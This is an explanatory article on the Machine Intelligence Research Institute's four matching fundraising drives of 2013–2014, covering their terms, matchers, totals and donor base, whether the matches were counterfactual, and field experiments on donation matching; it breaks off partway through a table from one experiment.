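# MIRI's summer and winter matching challenges, 2013–2014

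## What was MIRI in 2013, and whom did it ask for money?

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that works on the risks of artificial intelligence more capable than people. It ran four matching challenges, in the summers and winters of 2013 and 2014. In a matching challenge, a few large donors promise to add a set amount for each dollar that others give before a deadline. Charities of every size use this method, but it is hard to establish whether it raises money that they would not have received anyway. MIRI is a good case to study because it was small, it published its totals, and many of its supporters liked to argue about such questions.

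### The Singularity Institute becomes MIRI

Eliezer Yudkowsky, Brian Atkins and Sabine Atkins founded MIRI in July 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, according to Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. The "singularity" is a hypothetical point at which machines pass human intelligence and the future becomes very hard to predict. Luke Muehlhauser, a later director, recalled in the research part of MIRI's *2013 in Review* that for its first four years the Institute was in practice just Yudkowsky, doing early theory. By 2006 most of the work was outreach. The Institute held an annual conference, the Singularity Summit, and Yudkowsky wrote a long series of essays on reasoning well, first on the blog Overcoming Bias and then on LessWrong, a discussion site he started in 2009. Muehlhauser arrived as an intern in April 2011 and became executive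 director that November.

Singularity University (2012), a teaching organisation in Silicon Valley, announced in December 2012 that it had bought the Summit, along with the Singularity Institute's brand and web domain. The Institute therefore needed a new name, and deliberately chose a bland one. When it announced the change on 30 January, MIRI (2013) explained that researchers had warned that they could feel awkward working somewhere with a name that sounded narrow or partisan.

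MIRI now most wanted to attract researchers. Muehlhauser had told supporters in the Singularity Institute's *December 2012 Newsletter* (2012) that twelve years of movement-building had produced enough backers and potential recruits to declare "Mission Accomplished Well Enough to Pivot to Research." The following April, MIRI (2013) said it would do less public outreach and centre its research programme on the mathematics of "Friendly AI", which it defined as a stably self-improving AI with humane values. A machine that can rewrite its own program might lose its original goals, so the goals have to survive the rewriting. They also have to be goals that people would want it to keep.

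MIRI divided the open problems into philosophical and mathematical ones. The philosophical problems, such as how to extrapolate human values, were so confusing that nobody could yet state them precisely. Mathematicians could start on the mathematical problems right away. One of these was the "Löbian obstacle", the difficulty that an agent relying on formal proof has in approving a successor that reasons the same way.

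MIRI's case for starting with the mathematics was partly financial. Few people could do good work on AI strategy, so MIRI found that work hard to buy, while a small mathematics workshop cost only about $5,000. Mathematicians would also engage with a clear problem whether or not they cared about AI risk. The Fields medallist Timothy Gowers commented on one draft result within hours of MIRI posting it. Outreach seemed better suited to the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford and a new centre at Cambridge, which had university prestige that MIRI could not match.

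MIRI held five workshops in 2013, and 35 researchers took part. But at the end of that year, Yudkowsky was the only researcher among its five full-time staff. MIRI was therefore largely asking donors to fund a research institute it had yet to build.

### What it had given up

Selling the Summit ended the Institute's income from tickets, but the loss was probably small. Karnofsky (2011), a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, interviewed Institute staff in February 2011 and reported that the Summit brought in only slightly more than it cost. By his rough figures from that conversation, the Institute spent around $500,000 a year and had taken in $500,000 to $700,000 over the previous year, including $250,000 from the PayPal co-founder Peter Thiel. Some supporters had bought tickets in place of donating, so part of the lost revenue could come back as gifts. The more lasting loss may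 have been the yearly event itself, which had introduced thousands of people to the Institute's ideas.

That winter, MIRI told donors it was putting most of the money from the sale into a fund for Friendly AI researchers, separate from its daily operations.

The departure of the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR) had a more direct effect on donations. CFAR, which teaches people to reason and make decisions better, had developed inside the Institute. As late as July 2012, donors could earmark gifts for it in the Institute's own drive, according to *SI's Summer 2012 Matching Drive Ends July 31st* (2012). By 2013 it had separate finances. In the fundraising part of MIRI's *2013 in Review* (2014), Muehlhauser wrote that some donors who had supported the Institute for its rationality training had moved to CFAR, as planned, but he gave no figure for the loss. The two organizations were also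 now appealing to many of the same people, since CFAR was about to run its own fundraiser.

Grants did not fill the gap. MIRI began applying for them only in late 2013, and by the following March it had received none apart from free advertising from Google. In its newsletter for the first of the four drives, MIRI (2013) described itself as "entirely supported by private funders." Muehlhauser's approximate figures for March 2013 to February 2014 show how few of those funders carried most of the weight:

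| Source | Amount |
|---|---|
| Jed McCaleb, a cryptocurrency entrepreneur (in the currency XRP, at its value when given) | $525,000 |
| Peter Thiel | $250,000 |
| Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype | $100,000 |
| Other individuals, plus additions from their employers | $690,000 |
| Gifts in kind | $89,000 |
| Shopping and card schemes | $5,000 |

These sums add up to about $1.66 million, and three people gave just over half of it. Muehlhauser estimated that funding had grown about 75% from the year before, but warned that MIRI had changed so much that the comparison meant little.

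Relying on a few rich supporters is a legal risk for a charity as well as a financial one. A US public charity must normally get about a third of its support from the public. Small gifts count in full toward that share, but a large donor's gifts count only up to 2% of the charity's total support. A charity in MIRI's position therefore had reason to want many small donors, even if a few large ones could have covered its budget.

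### How a matching challenge works

A matching challenge uses large donors' money to encourage smaller donors to give. A large donor who puts up the matching money is a matcher, and the most that the matchers will pay in a drive is the cap. In the summer of 2013, MIRI offered a 1:1 match, meaning one matching dollar for each dollar given, with a cap of $200,000. Under those terms, a $1,000 gift made before the deadline brings in another $1,000 from the matchers. If the other donors give $150,000 in total, the matchers add $150,000, the charity receives $300,000, and the last $50,000 of the matchers' pledge goes unclaimed. If the other donors give $250,000, the matchers add only $200,000, so the charity receives $450,000 and the final $50,000 of gifts is unmatched.

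If donors other than the matchers give G dollars and the match is capped at C, the charity receives G plus the smaller of G and C. Below the cap, each gift appears to count double. Fundraisers use this in their appeals, and MIRI's urged readers to "double your impact." The doubling is real only if the matchers would have kept the unclaimed money, and the terms of a drive don't show whether they would have.

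### The drives before 2013

By 2013 the Institute had been raising money through matching drives for more than seven years. According to Timelines, Thiel matched gifts up to a total of $100,000 in a drive from December 2005 to February 2006, and other donors gave enough to claim the full amount.

On 10 May 2007, Boing Boing's *Singularity Institute raising money for "stable self-improving systems"* reported a more ambitious challenge, for $400,000 with Thiel's backing. *A Little Friendly Cooperative Competition*, on the longevity blog Fight Aging!, reprinted what appears to be Thiel's own statement, pledging $200,000 in matching funds and another $50,000 if donors matched half of the challenge within the first 45 days. The outcome is uncertain. In a later online discussion, two commenters gave different accounts from memory. One said the drive had not reached halfway by its deadline, and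 the other put the total at about $270,000. Both could be right if the total includes late gifts or some of the matching money.

After that, the Institute lowered its goals and the matchers changed. Michael Anissimov, who handled its media work, announced the *Tallinn-Evans $125,000 Singularity Challenge* for the winter of 2010–11. Tallinn and Edwin Evans, who ran a mobile software startup, provided the money. The following summer's drive had the same $125,000 cap and a deadline of 31 August, but MIRI's *Announcing the $125,000 Summer Singularity Challenge* (2011) lists many matchers. Evans was among them again, along with Rick Schwall, the PayPal co-founder Luke Nosek and the search company Quixey. The Institute had begun to recruit matchers from among its ordinary supporters.

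These supporters did not give automatically. A LessWrong post about the next appeal, at the end of 2011, was titled *Singularity Institute $100,000 end-of-year fundraiser only 20% filled so far*. In the comments, one reader advised others to study Karnofsky's interview first and complained that the staff had told him they had no immediate plans for new money. Someone replied that the interview was old and that the Institute had since published a strategic plan.

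Both 2012 drives reached their goals. The summer drive had raised $70,000 of its $150,000 goal at one point in July, so more than half of the money came after that. MIRI's *August 2012 Newsletter* (2012) reported the full $150,000, or $300,000 with the match. The winter drive opened on 6 December, the day Singularity University announced its purchase of the Summit, with a cap of $115,000 and a deadline of 5 January. According to MIRI's *2012 Winter Matching Challenge a Success!*, the drive ran for 45 days, to 20 January 2013, and raised $230,000 including the match. That was half as long again as the original terms allowed, so the deadline looks less firm than the appeal had implied.

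Eight people put up the matching money that winter, including Evans, Alexei Andreev and Mihály Bárász. Andreev would match again in the drives of 2013–14. Bárász, a Google employee, had spent a week in November at the Institute's first workshop on Friendly AI mathematics. At this level, the matchers and the donors they matched belonged to much the same circle.

### Who gave

In early 2014 Muehlhauser tried to find out where that circle came from. MIRI asked nearly everyone who had given more than $3,000 in 2013 how they had first come across it and why they gave. About 35 people answered. Twenty-one had found MIRI through Yudkowsky's posts on Overcoming Bias or LessWrong, and four through *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, his serial novel that reimagines Harry as a student of scientific thinking. Nearly all said they gave partly because they thought the mission highly important.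 About half also said they were excited about the new technical research, an early sign that the change of direction had not put off the larger donors who stayed. The survey did not cover small donors or those who had left for CFAR or stopped giving.

Muehlhauser found a different pattern among the people he met who were helping MIRI for the first time, with money or research. He wrote in the outreach part of MIRI's *2013 in Review* that their most common first contact was the Harry Potter novel, followed by Yudkowsky's essays. The two findings are compatible, because the essays were several years old by then and their readers had had longer to start giving thousands of dollars. MIRI treated the novel as a serious recruiting tool, keeping Yudkowsky on salary while he wrote new chapters and giving away more than 2,500 paperback copies of the opening ones.

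Approaching strangers directly had worked badly. Muehlhauser estimated that talks at Stanford, Oxford, Facebook and two smaller technology companies had reached about 145 people, and he knew of nothing MIRI had gained from them beyond contact with its existing supporters. A talk at a gathering of effective altruists, people who try to work out how to do the most good with their time and money, did lead to some donations. The new website drew nearly twice as many monthly visitors as the old one, but the newsletter list grew only from 9,152 to 10,024 over the year.

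His explanation was "inferential distance", LessWrong's term for the number of steps of argument between what a listener already believes and the conclusion. MIRI's case for Friendly AI took too many steps to cover in a single talk. In his fundraising review he concluded that it remained very difficult to win donors who had not already spent a long time with ideas about effective altruism, rationality or the risks of advanced AI. MIRI would therefore steer newcomers toward the communities that discussed those ideas, and ask the newcomers for money later, if at all.

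One donor's account shows how long that could take. In MIRI's *Donor Story #1*, an anonymous supporter described being won over on LessWrong, partly by a critique of the Institute that Karnofsky had published there in 2012. The donor thought several of Karnofsky's objections were plainly mistaken, then found that Muehlhauser and Yudkowsky had rejected them for similar reasons, and came to trust the organisation as a result. The decision still took four months of reading and reflection, and the donor then put off giving while work and leisure took precedence. The donor had settled on MIRI before the summer matching challenge became a factor, but wrote that the challenge "finally forced my hand" and supplied "a convenient excuse to actually hit the button." MIRI chose this story for publication, so it may not be typical.

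## Who matched the gifts, on what terms, and how much came in?

All four drives reached their caps. Three offered a 1:1 match, while the winter 2013 drive matched some donors' gifts 3:1. The totals in the table include the matching money. For the three 1:1 drives, they are MIRI's own rounded figures. MIRI gave no dollar total when it announced the winter 2013 result, so the range for that drive is derived from its terms, as explained below.

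| | Summer 2013 | Winter 2013 | Summer 2014 | Winter 2014 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planned dates | July to 15 August 2013 | December 2013 to 15 January 2014 | July to 15 August 2014 | December 2014 to 10 January 2015 |
| Matchers | Jaan Tallinn, Loren Merritt, Rick Schwall, Alexei Andreev | Peter Thiel | Jaan Tallinn, Edwin Evans, Rick Schwall | Peter Thiel |
| Match | 1:1 | 1:1, or 3:1 for new large donors | 1:1 | 1:1 |
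| Cap | $200,000 | $250,000 | $200,000 | $100,000 |
| Other donors | "Dozens" | Ten new large donors, plus others | 116 | 83 |
| Finish | Last evening | Three weeks early | Around the deadline | Before the end of December |
| Total | $400,000 | About $333,000 to $400,000 (calculated) | Just over $400,000 | $200,000 |

### The three 1:1 drives

The summer 2013 drive was MIRI's first since its turn to research, and its matching cap was well above the previous winter's $115,000. MIRI (2013) named the four matchers but not how much each contributed. Since Tallinn gave only $100,000 that year, the other three must have supplied at least half of the match, unless he paid part of his share later.

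Merritt, Evans and Schwall were regular donors. MIRI's *Top Contributors* credits Merritt with $750,000 over the years, Evans with about $639,000 and Schwall with about $574,000, including the matching funds their gifts attracted. Merritt develops x264, a video compression library, and Schwall founded an organisation called Saving Humanity from Homo Sapiens, according to MIRI's *Transparency and Financials*.

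At 8:45pm Pacific time on 15 August, the last evening of the drive, MIRI announced on Facebook that it was $555 short of its goal. Eight minutes later, Benjamin Hoffman gave exactly $555. MIRI's *2013 Summer Matching Challenge Completed!* (2013) put the total at $400,000 and called the drive the largest fundraiser in the organisation's history.

A year later MIRI (2014) offered the same ratio and cap, with Evans replacing Merritt and Andreev among the matching donors. Evans also chaired MIRI's board, according to the 2014 tax return in ProPublica's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc*, so part of the match came from inside the organisation. Employers' contributions and the full value of six-month pledges to give monthly counted toward the goal, so a drive could reach it before all the money had arrived.

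MIRI announced this drive in stages a few days apart, first on its blog, then to readers of the Harry Potter novel, then in its newsletter and last on LessWrong, to learn how donors were hearing about the appeal. One LessWrong reader complained that this left the site's users only a week to donate, with the drive not yet half complete.

Another reader in the comments under MIRI (2014) had seen the progress bar at about $80,000 from 99 donors, and later at about $190,000 from 104. If the bar was accurate, about $110,000 had come from five new donors and perhaps some earlier ones giving again, which is more than the first 99 had given in total. One commenter had sent a cheque for $15,000. A handful of large gifts seem to have decided whether the drive succeeded, even though it ended with 116 donors.

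MIRI's *2014 Summer Matching Challenge Completed!* (2014) reported that the drive raised "more than $400,000". That figure excludes gifts of Stellar, a new cryptocurrency that Jed McCaleb launched during the drive. Holders of more than 3,000 accounts sent MIRI over 850,000 units, which MIRI accepted but did not count toward the match because their market value was still unstable.

For winter 2014, Thiel pledged $150,000 unconditionally and another $100,000 if other donors matched it, according to a footnote in the appeal (MIRI 2014). His $250,000 total equaled the previous winter's cap, but now only $100,000 depended on other donors. MIRI said the drive was also smaller because it had already done much more fundraising that year than it had by the previous December.

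Muehlhauser offered to take phone calls from donors who wanted to compare MIRI with other charities before giving. The drive filled so quickly that it ended before MIRI had posted it on LessWrong. *January 2015 Newsletter* (Muehlhauser, 2015) reported $200,000 and more than 80 donors.

### Three dollars for one

In winter 2013 Thiel matched most gifts 1:1, up to a cap of $250,000. He paid three dollars for each dollar from new large donors, whom MIRI defined as people who had previously given it less than $5,000 in total and who now gave or pledged $5,000 or more. The higher rate applied to the whole gift, so a new donor who gave $4,999 would draw $4,999 from Thiel, while one who gave $5,000 would draw $15,000.

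MIRI also made the $5,000 threshold easier to reach. A donor could pledge $834 a month for six months, or give Bitcoin or XRP worth $5,000 on the day of the gift. Employer matches also counted toward the threshold. If a donor gave $2,500 and their employer matched it 1:1, Thiel would add $15,000, and MIRI would receive $20,000, eight times what the donor had paid.

MIRI expected to need many gifts at the higher rate to reach the cap. Ten new large donors gave, a number that MIRI's *Winter 2013 Fundraiser Completed!* called uncommonly high. The last gift came from Patrick LaVictoire, who attributed it to his "altruism tip jar habit." MIRI then told supporters who were torn between it and CFAR to give to CFAR, whose own drive was still open. MIRI seems to have stopped asking for gifts once it reached the cap, which helps explain why its totals were so close to the amount the terms allowed.

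The terms also make it possible to estimate what this drive raised. Let L be the amount that new large donors gave, including any additions from their employers, and let S be all the other gifts. Thiel's payments came to 3L + S, and the cap fixes that sum at $250,000. Subtracting 2L leaves what the donors themselves gave:

L + S = $250,000 − 2L

With Thiel's $250,000 on top, MIRI received $500,000 − 2L.

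The ten gifts of at least $5,000 totaled at least $50,000. They could not have totaled more than $83,333, because Thiel's triple match on that amount would use up his whole $250,000 cap. Donors other than Thiel therefore gave between about $83,000 and $150,000, and the drive brought in between about $333,000 and $400,000 including his match.

This assumes that the drive used the full cap, that Thiel matched all ten large gifts entirely at 3:1, and that no unmatched money came in. MIRI's accounts support the first assumption, since they show exactly $250,000 from Thiel for the year. Comments under the LessWrong version of MIRI's appeal narrow the range slightly, because they mention a $10,000 gift from an established donor that did not qualify for the higher rate. If Thiel matched that gift 1:1, L was at most $80,000 and the total was at least $340,000.

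Once a drive is certain to reach its cap, each extra dollar given at the 3:1 rate lowers the total raised by two dollars, because it uses as much matching money as three dollars given at 1:1. A 1:1 match with the same cap could have produced $500,000, but other donors would have had to give $250,000 to claim all the matching money, and they had given only $200,000 in that summer's record drive. MIRI gave up some of the possible total for a better chance of claiming all of Thiel's money, and it gained ten larger donors whom it could ask again.

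### How much of MIRI's income came from the drives

The summer and winter drives of 2013 together raised between $733,000 and $800,000, a little under half of the $1.66 million of income MIRI listed for March 2013 to February 2014. The share is approximate because some monthly pledges from the winter drive would have continued after February.

The two drives' share of the income rises to about two thirds if we exclude McCaleb's $525,000 gift of XRP, the currency of the Ripple payment network he had created. Muehlhauser told CoinDesk, in *Ripple Creator Donates $500k in XRP to Artificial Intelligence Research Charity*, that he asked McCaleb for advice on accepting XRP in late 2013 and learned that McCaleb had already been thinking of giving some. The gift was the largest single contribution MIRI had ever received, and it had no obvious connection to a matching offer.

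MIRI evidently did not count McCaleb's gift toward the winter drive, although he was a new donor and the drive accepted XRP. At the 3:1 rate, less than a sixth of his gift would have used up all the matching money Thiel had offered, but MIRI credited ten new large donors and a final gift from LaVictoire with completing the drive.

The gift of XRP was hard to value. MIRI planned to convert some of it into dollars and Bitcoin, sell some to supporters and hold much of the rest as an investment. By 27 March 2014 it had sold about a quarter of its XRP for about $227,000, at well above the price on the day of the gift. That summer, a LessWrong commenter noted that XRP had fallen to a quarter of its earlier value. According to ProPublica, MIRI lost $129,329 on assets it sold during 2014, and XRP may account for some of that loss.

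For 2014 MIRI switched to calendar years, so its figures overlap with the earlier list by two months. MIRI's *2014 review* (2015) gave total contributions of $1,237,557 and named the largest sources. The last line of sources in this table is what remains after subtracting them:

| Source, 2014 | Approximate amount | Part from matchers or prizes |
|---|---|---|
| Summer drive | $400,000 | $200,000 |
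| Winter drive | $200,000 | $100,000 |
| SV Gives, a one-day event | $175,000 | $63,000 |
| Thiel Foundation, unconditional | $150,000 | – |
| Jed McCaleb, in XRP | $105,000 | – |
| Everyone else | $208,000 | – |

The two drives brought in about $600,000, or 48% of MIRI's contributions for the year. Ordinary donors gave about $300,000 of this, roughly a quarter of the year's contributions, and the matchers gave the same amount on the condition that the donors did.

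### A day of ten-dollar gifts

The Silicon Valley Community Foundation organised Silicon Valley Gives (SV Gives), a 24-hour appeal for hundreds of charities, on 6 May 2014. Every hour, the charity with the most individual donors won $2,000. The minimum gift was $10, and the same person could give again each hour.

MIRI's *Calling all MIRI supporters for unique May 6 giving* (2014) asked supporters to give $10 in every hour they were awake and told them which hours mattered most. MIRI aimed for the overnight prizes because it had many supporters abroad, who would be awake while most Californian donors were asleep. The organisers also offered $300,000 in matching funds, but all the charities were competing for the money and it ran out fast.

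At first, each charity could win only one hourly prize. According to a commenter on the appeal, the organisers corrected this after MIRI contacted them, and MIRI then won 20 in a row. Those 20 prizes would be worth $40,000. MIRI's running tally of donations reached $110,245, before prizes and matching (MIRI, 2014).

Microsoft (2014) reported that the event raised $8,000,833 for 674 nonprofits. MIRI received nearly fifteen times the average of just under $12,000. The event also brought in most of MIRI's new donors in 2014, although they mainly gave small sums. The $63,000 in prizes and matching came from funders who, as MIRI put it, "wouldn't normally contribute to MIRI," unlike Tallinn, Thiel and the chairman of its board.

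In spring 2014, MIRI set a goal of raising $1.7 million in the year to March 2015, which it described as a stretch that it might well miss. Even with SV Gives, contributions for calendar 2014 were about $460,000 below that figure. Muehlhauser had expected to spend more of his time on fundraising, but soon after setting the goal MIRI decided to concentrate on recruiting researchers, which he still thought had been the right choice. Excluding McCaleb's gifts, contributions grew slightly from 2013 to 2014.

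### What the money paid for

In its appeals, MIRI promised workshops, researchers and papers, but it did not tie the proceeds of any drive to a particular project. The money went into its general funds, and MIRI did not spend much of it right away. According to ProPublica, MIRI received $1,329,419 in contributions in calendar 2013 and spent $702,093. In 2014 it spent $947,787 and ended the year with net assets of about $2.2 million, more than two years of spending at the 2014 rate. MIRI had mentioned endowments for researchers among its plans in the summer 2013 appeal, so it had intended to save some of the money.

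Workshops were the most immediate use of the money. In its summer 2013 appeal, MIRI promised one in September and another in December, and it held both, along with a third in November. A small workshop cost about $5,000, so one summer drive could have paid for 80 of them. Hiring the people MIRI hoped to find at the workshops would cost more.

According to Timelines, Nate Soares was working at Google when he came to his first MIRI workshop in December 2013. The winter drive was running at the time, and its appeal had listed workshops as a way to identify candidates for MIRI to hire. Soares and Benja Fallenstein joined as full-time research fellows in April 2014. MIRI's wages for non-executive staff rose from about $80,000 in 2013 to about $254,000 in 2014.

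MIRI held only one research workshop in 2014 so that its researchers had time to write up existing results and it could put more effort into recruiting. It released 14 technical papers and reports that year. In 2013 it had released 10, seven of them unusually short. The 2014 publications included an overview of MIRI's research agenda, which newcomers could use to learn what the open problems were.

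MIRI also launched MIRIx, a programme that supported independent groups of mathematicians and computer scientists studying that agenda. There were eight groups by the summer 2014 drive, and 13 groups in five countries by the winter drive. About 85 people had attended at least one MIRIx workshop by March 2015. A graduate student who gave to the summer 2014 drive remarked that the gift more than returned what MIRI had reimbursed for lunch at the Tel Aviv group.

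By then MIRI had four full-time technical researchers, up from one at the start of 2014. The newest was LaVictoire, whose gift had closed the winter 2013 drive. Muehlhauser still thought the research programme had grown more slowly than he had planned. He blamed this mostly on having too few staff to start new recruiting efforts, and did not mention a lack of money.

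## Did the matching bring in money that MIRI would not otherwise have had?

Over the four drives, the matchers paid MIRI $750,000, and everyone else gave or pledged roughly $583,000 to $650,000. Some of this money would probably have reached MIRI without matching. The matchers might have given their share regardless, and the other donors might have given just as much, perhaps a few months later.

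### Would the matchers have given anyway?

In December 2011 GiveWell considered offering its readers a donation match. Some donors were already planning six-figure gifts to its recommended charities and would almost certainly have let GiveWell call those gifts matching funds. GiveWell expected the offer to bring in more money but decided against it because the large gifts were coming anyway. GiveWell called such a match illusory in *Why you shouldn’t let “donation matching” affect your giving*, and guessed that illusory matching was the norm because it is the easiest kind to offer.

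GiveWell also described two kinds of matching in which the funder really would withhold money if others did not give. In coordination matching, a project needs a fixed sum, and a funder will pay part of it only if others supply the rest. GiveWell thought charities rarely had this in mind when they advertised a match. In influence matching, the funder already likes the charity but makes the gift conditional to persuade other donors to give, so a dollar from someone else does bring the charity two dollars. GiveWell still advised donors to ignore influence matching, because responding to it might lead them away from a better charity and would encourage funders to attach conditions to gifts they would otherwise make unconditionally.

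Jeff Kaufman's *The Counterfactual Validity of Donation Matching* described a range of matches. At one end, a foundation finds a charity $5 million short, matches gifts up to $2.5 million and plans to cover any remaining gap. If the public gives $1 million, the foundation pays $1 million as a match and $3 million afterwards, so the charity gets the same $5 million it would have if the public had given nothing. In the next case, the funder pays the same amount whatever others do, so each gift adds only its own value. In the third, the funder withholds unclaimed money but later spends it on something the donor values about as much. A gift comes close to counting double only at the far end of the range, where the funder would otherwise have spent the money on something the donor values much less.

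Kaufman asked what a match is worth to a donor. Whether the match added to MIRI's income depends only on whether it was counterfactual, meaning that MIRI would not have received the matching money if the other donors had not given.

By MIRI's own account, the matching mostly did not bring in extra money. MIRI wrote in *Grants and fundraisers* in July 2015 that most of its large donors were happy to give whether or not it raised the matching funds, though it did not name the exceptions. The matchers' records fit this account. Tallinn, Evans and Schwall had each matched gifts more than once, and Evans, the chairman of the board, seems unlikely to have withheld money because a drive fell slightly short.

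Of the matching gifts, Thiel's in winter 2014 is the most likely to have been truly conditional. MIRI's *2014 Winter Matching Challenge* (2014) counted only the conditional $100,000 of his $250,000 as a match. A charity that wanted only to advertise the biggest possible match would have tried to present the whole sum that way. But Thiel gave the same total the winter before, and Karnofsky had reported a gift of that size from him in 2010–11, which suggests that he usually gave this amount each year, whatever the terms.

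The four drives can't show whether the matching brought in extra money, because they all reached their caps and no matcher had to decide what to do with unclaimed money. Thiel's 2007 challenge, which may have missed its goal, is closer to a test. In a 2011 LessWrong discussion, one commenter guessed that the shortfall had reduced Thiel's later giving, but had no figures to support this.

That discussion began when a reader asked what the matchers in the Institute's summer drive would do with their money if nobody claimed it, and whether they had all agreed to spend it on a giant party. One matcher, Guy Srinivasan, liked the idea and pledged that if the drive reached only 80% of its goal, Srinivasan would give 80% of a planned $1,100 and spend the rest on a party that would not otherwise have happened. When Srinivasan repeated the pledge in the comments under GiveWell's post, Karnofsky replied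 that it did sound like extortion, and that if enough donors refused to respond to such threats, matchers would have no reason to make them and would simply give the money.

A matcher in CFAR's winter 2014 drive, which narrowly missed its target, acted on the same principle. In a comment under Kaufman's post, this donor described a plan to pay only the same percentage of the pledge as the drive had raised of its target, and to put most of the rest into savings. So at least some matchers in MIRI's circle took their conditions seriously.

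Such a promise is hard to verify, even for a charity that tries. When GiveWell began offering matches around 2020, it accepted matching money only from donors who confirmed they would not otherwise have given it, checked their giving history, and arranged to return any unclaimed money. In *GiveWell Donation Matching* (2021), Kaufman objected that this still relied heavily on the donor's word. He suggested GiveWell could turn down a fraction of the offers and check that those donors did not spend the money on something just as good.

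Many people who work for charities doubt that matches are real. Charity Navigator's *The Matching Mirage* reports a live poll of 122 nonprofit professionals by MatchNice, which promotes its own approach to donation matching. In the poll, 55% did not believe that advertised matches depended on other people's gifts, and 70% believed that charities presented money they had already secured as a match. The respondents were not a random sample, but they had little reason to make their own profession look worse.

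The matching money that most clearly depended on donors' gifts came from their employers. A commenter under GiveWell's post noted that Microsoft would match up to $12,000 a year in gifts to any US charity with MIRI's legal status, and that Google had a similar scheme. Neither company was likely to send money to MIRI unless an employee gave first. GiveWell did not object to schemes that let employees choose the charity, and Kaufman thought donors could reasonably respect them. Because these contributions also counted toward MIRI's drives, a Google employee's gift could draw a real match from Google as well as a doubtful one from the drive.

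### When the drive is going to succeed anyway

Even if every matcher would have kept the unclaimed money, a gift doubles only if the drive would otherwise have fallen short. Let p be the chance of that. In a 1:1 drive, a small gift of g dollars then adds, on average:

g × (1 + p)

A gift counts double if the drive is certain to fall short of its cap without it. If the drive is sure to reach its cap anyway, the gift adds only its own amount, because the matchers will pay in full either way. In summer 2014, MIRI was still inviting supporters to "double your impact". By then they had seen at least four drives in a row succeed, so they had reason to think the drive would probably reach its cap without their gifts.

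If the donor whose $555 gift closed the summer 2013 drive had not given, someone else would very likely have filled the gap by midnight. The gap was small, it had taken only eight minutes to fill, and three hours remained. If someone else would have filled it, the gift added at most $555, and it added nothing if that other donor saw that the drive was over and kept the money. If nobody else would have given in those three hours, the gift brought MIRI $1,110 with the match.

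The drive finished at its cap, so the same test applies to the earlier gifts. Without one of the $50 gifts, MIRI would have been $605 short that evening and would probably have found the money. Without one of the $5,000 gifts, it would have been $5,555 short, which a late appeal on Facebook might not have covered. The larger gifts were therefore more likely to have brought in matching money, if the matchers meant what they promised.

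### Counting the same dollars twice

A 2016 essay on an effective altruism forum objected to the claim "double your impact" even when the match is real. In its example, two strangers, Alice and Bob, each have $1 to give to a charity. Alice promises to match the next dollar, and Bob gives one. Alice thinks she has caused $2 to reach the charity, because Bob responded to her offer. Bob thinks he has caused $2 too, because his dollar released Alice's. Together they claim credit for $4, but the charity has received only $2.

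The double counting is sometimes correct. If Alice and Bob would both have spent their dollars on ice cream, and each gives only because the other does, either one could have cost the charity $2 by refusing. According to the essay, a match can be a good bargain in this case. Each gives up an ice cream that the other doesn't care about, and both get a better-funded charity.

Its stronger example has two donors, Carl and Denise, who would each have given $1 to charity A anyway. A does 3 units of good per dollar and charity B does 2, so their gifts would have achieved 6 units. Then B persuades Carl to offer a match. Carl and Denise each reason that giving $1 to B will bring B $2 and do 4 units of good, compared with 3 from giving to A. Each overlooks that the other's dollar would otherwise have gone to A, so they both switch and together achieve only 4 units.

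Many of MIRI's donors probably resembled Carl and Denise. They came from communities where people compared charities and planned their giving, and some were choosing between MIRI and CFAR. A match could shift their donations from one good cause to another while appearing to increase the total. Other donors had not planned to give at all, and their gifts might well have come from money they would otherwise have spent on themselves. The drives' totals don't separate the two groups.

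### Did the offer move other donors?

When MIRI gave up matching in 2015, it still described it as an excellent way to get donors excited, and thought the deadline created urgency. For example, the anonymous supporter in its donor story had put off giving until the summer 2013 challenge. Another donor to that drive gave $1,000, set a reminder to consider a second gift before the offer ran out, and later gave another $1,000.

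Seeing other people give also helped. In the comments on MIRI's LessWrong announcement of the drive (2013), a student reported giving $10 and hoped to inspire someone else. Another student then made a first donation and wrote that "public announcement of donations really does motivate!" A third reader already knew about the drive from MIRI's blog but gave only after reading the thread. None of this required matching money. MIRI could have set a deadline and published a running total without it, although a match gave people a reason to care about both.

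Kaufman made a similar observation about a matching event at his office. In *Participating in Donation Matching* (2016), he judged that most of the sponsors would have given anyway and that phrases like "double your impact" were misleading. But he also thought such offers brought in more donations, and that most people simply enjoyed giving together.

A matching condition can also be useful to the matcher. One participant in the 2011 LessWrong discussion suspected that Thiel had used his 2007 challenge to find out how much popular support the Institute had. A large donor who can't easily judge a research programme might reasonably treat other people's gifts as evidence. Matchers have another reason to wait for small gifts, because the law limits how much a public charity can rely on a few donors. GiveWell responded to the related argument that matching signals confidence by saying that a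 large public gift with no conditions could signal confidence too.

It is harder to tell how many of the gifts were just made early. In summer 2013, MIRI let existing monthly donors count six months of donations toward the drive if they pledged to continue. One was giving $1,000 a month, and another had been giving for about two years. Much of this money would have come anyway, but it still used up part of the matching cap. One reader, on learning that MIRI ran a match about every six months, suggested that monthly donors stop and save their money for the next one. Another objected that MIRI had said it preferred a steady income. The six-month rule removed the incentive to wait, but it also meant matching gifts that donors would have made without it.

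### What field experiments found

Economists have tested matching by sending different appeals to randomly chosen groups. Karlan and List (2007), in *Does Price Matter in Charitable Giving?*, worked with a liberal US nonprofit concerned with civil liberties. In August 2005 it wrote to 50,083 past donors. A third received an ordinary appeal, and the rest received nearly the same letter with a 1:1, 2:1 or 3:1 match. Karlan and List counted the gifts that arrived within a month:

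| Offer | Letters | Gave | Average gift | Raised per letter, excluding the match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No match | 16,687 | 1.8% | $45.54 | $0.81 |
| 1:1 | 11,133 | 2.1% | $45.14 | $0.94 |
| 2:1 | 11,134 | 2.3% | $45.34 | $1.03 |
| 3:1 | 11,129 | 2.3% | $41.25 | $0.94 |

Taken together, the match offers raised giving per letter by 19% because more people gave. The average gift did not rise. The higher ratios had no detectable advantage over 1:1, and changing the stated cap made no meaningful difference. Giving per letter rose by 55% in states that had voted for George W. Bush in 2004 and hardly at all in the others.

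The letters without a match did not mention a large donor, so the increase might have come from learning that such a donor existed. Huck and Rasul (2010), in *Matched Fundraising*, designed an experiment to separate the two effects. In June 2006 the Bavarian State Opera wrote to its customers to raise money for a project for disadvantaged children. Huck and Rasul compared four versions of the letter, which went to about 14,000 people:

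| Letter | Average gift | Average received, including the match |
|---|---|---|
| No large donor mentioned | €74 | €74 |
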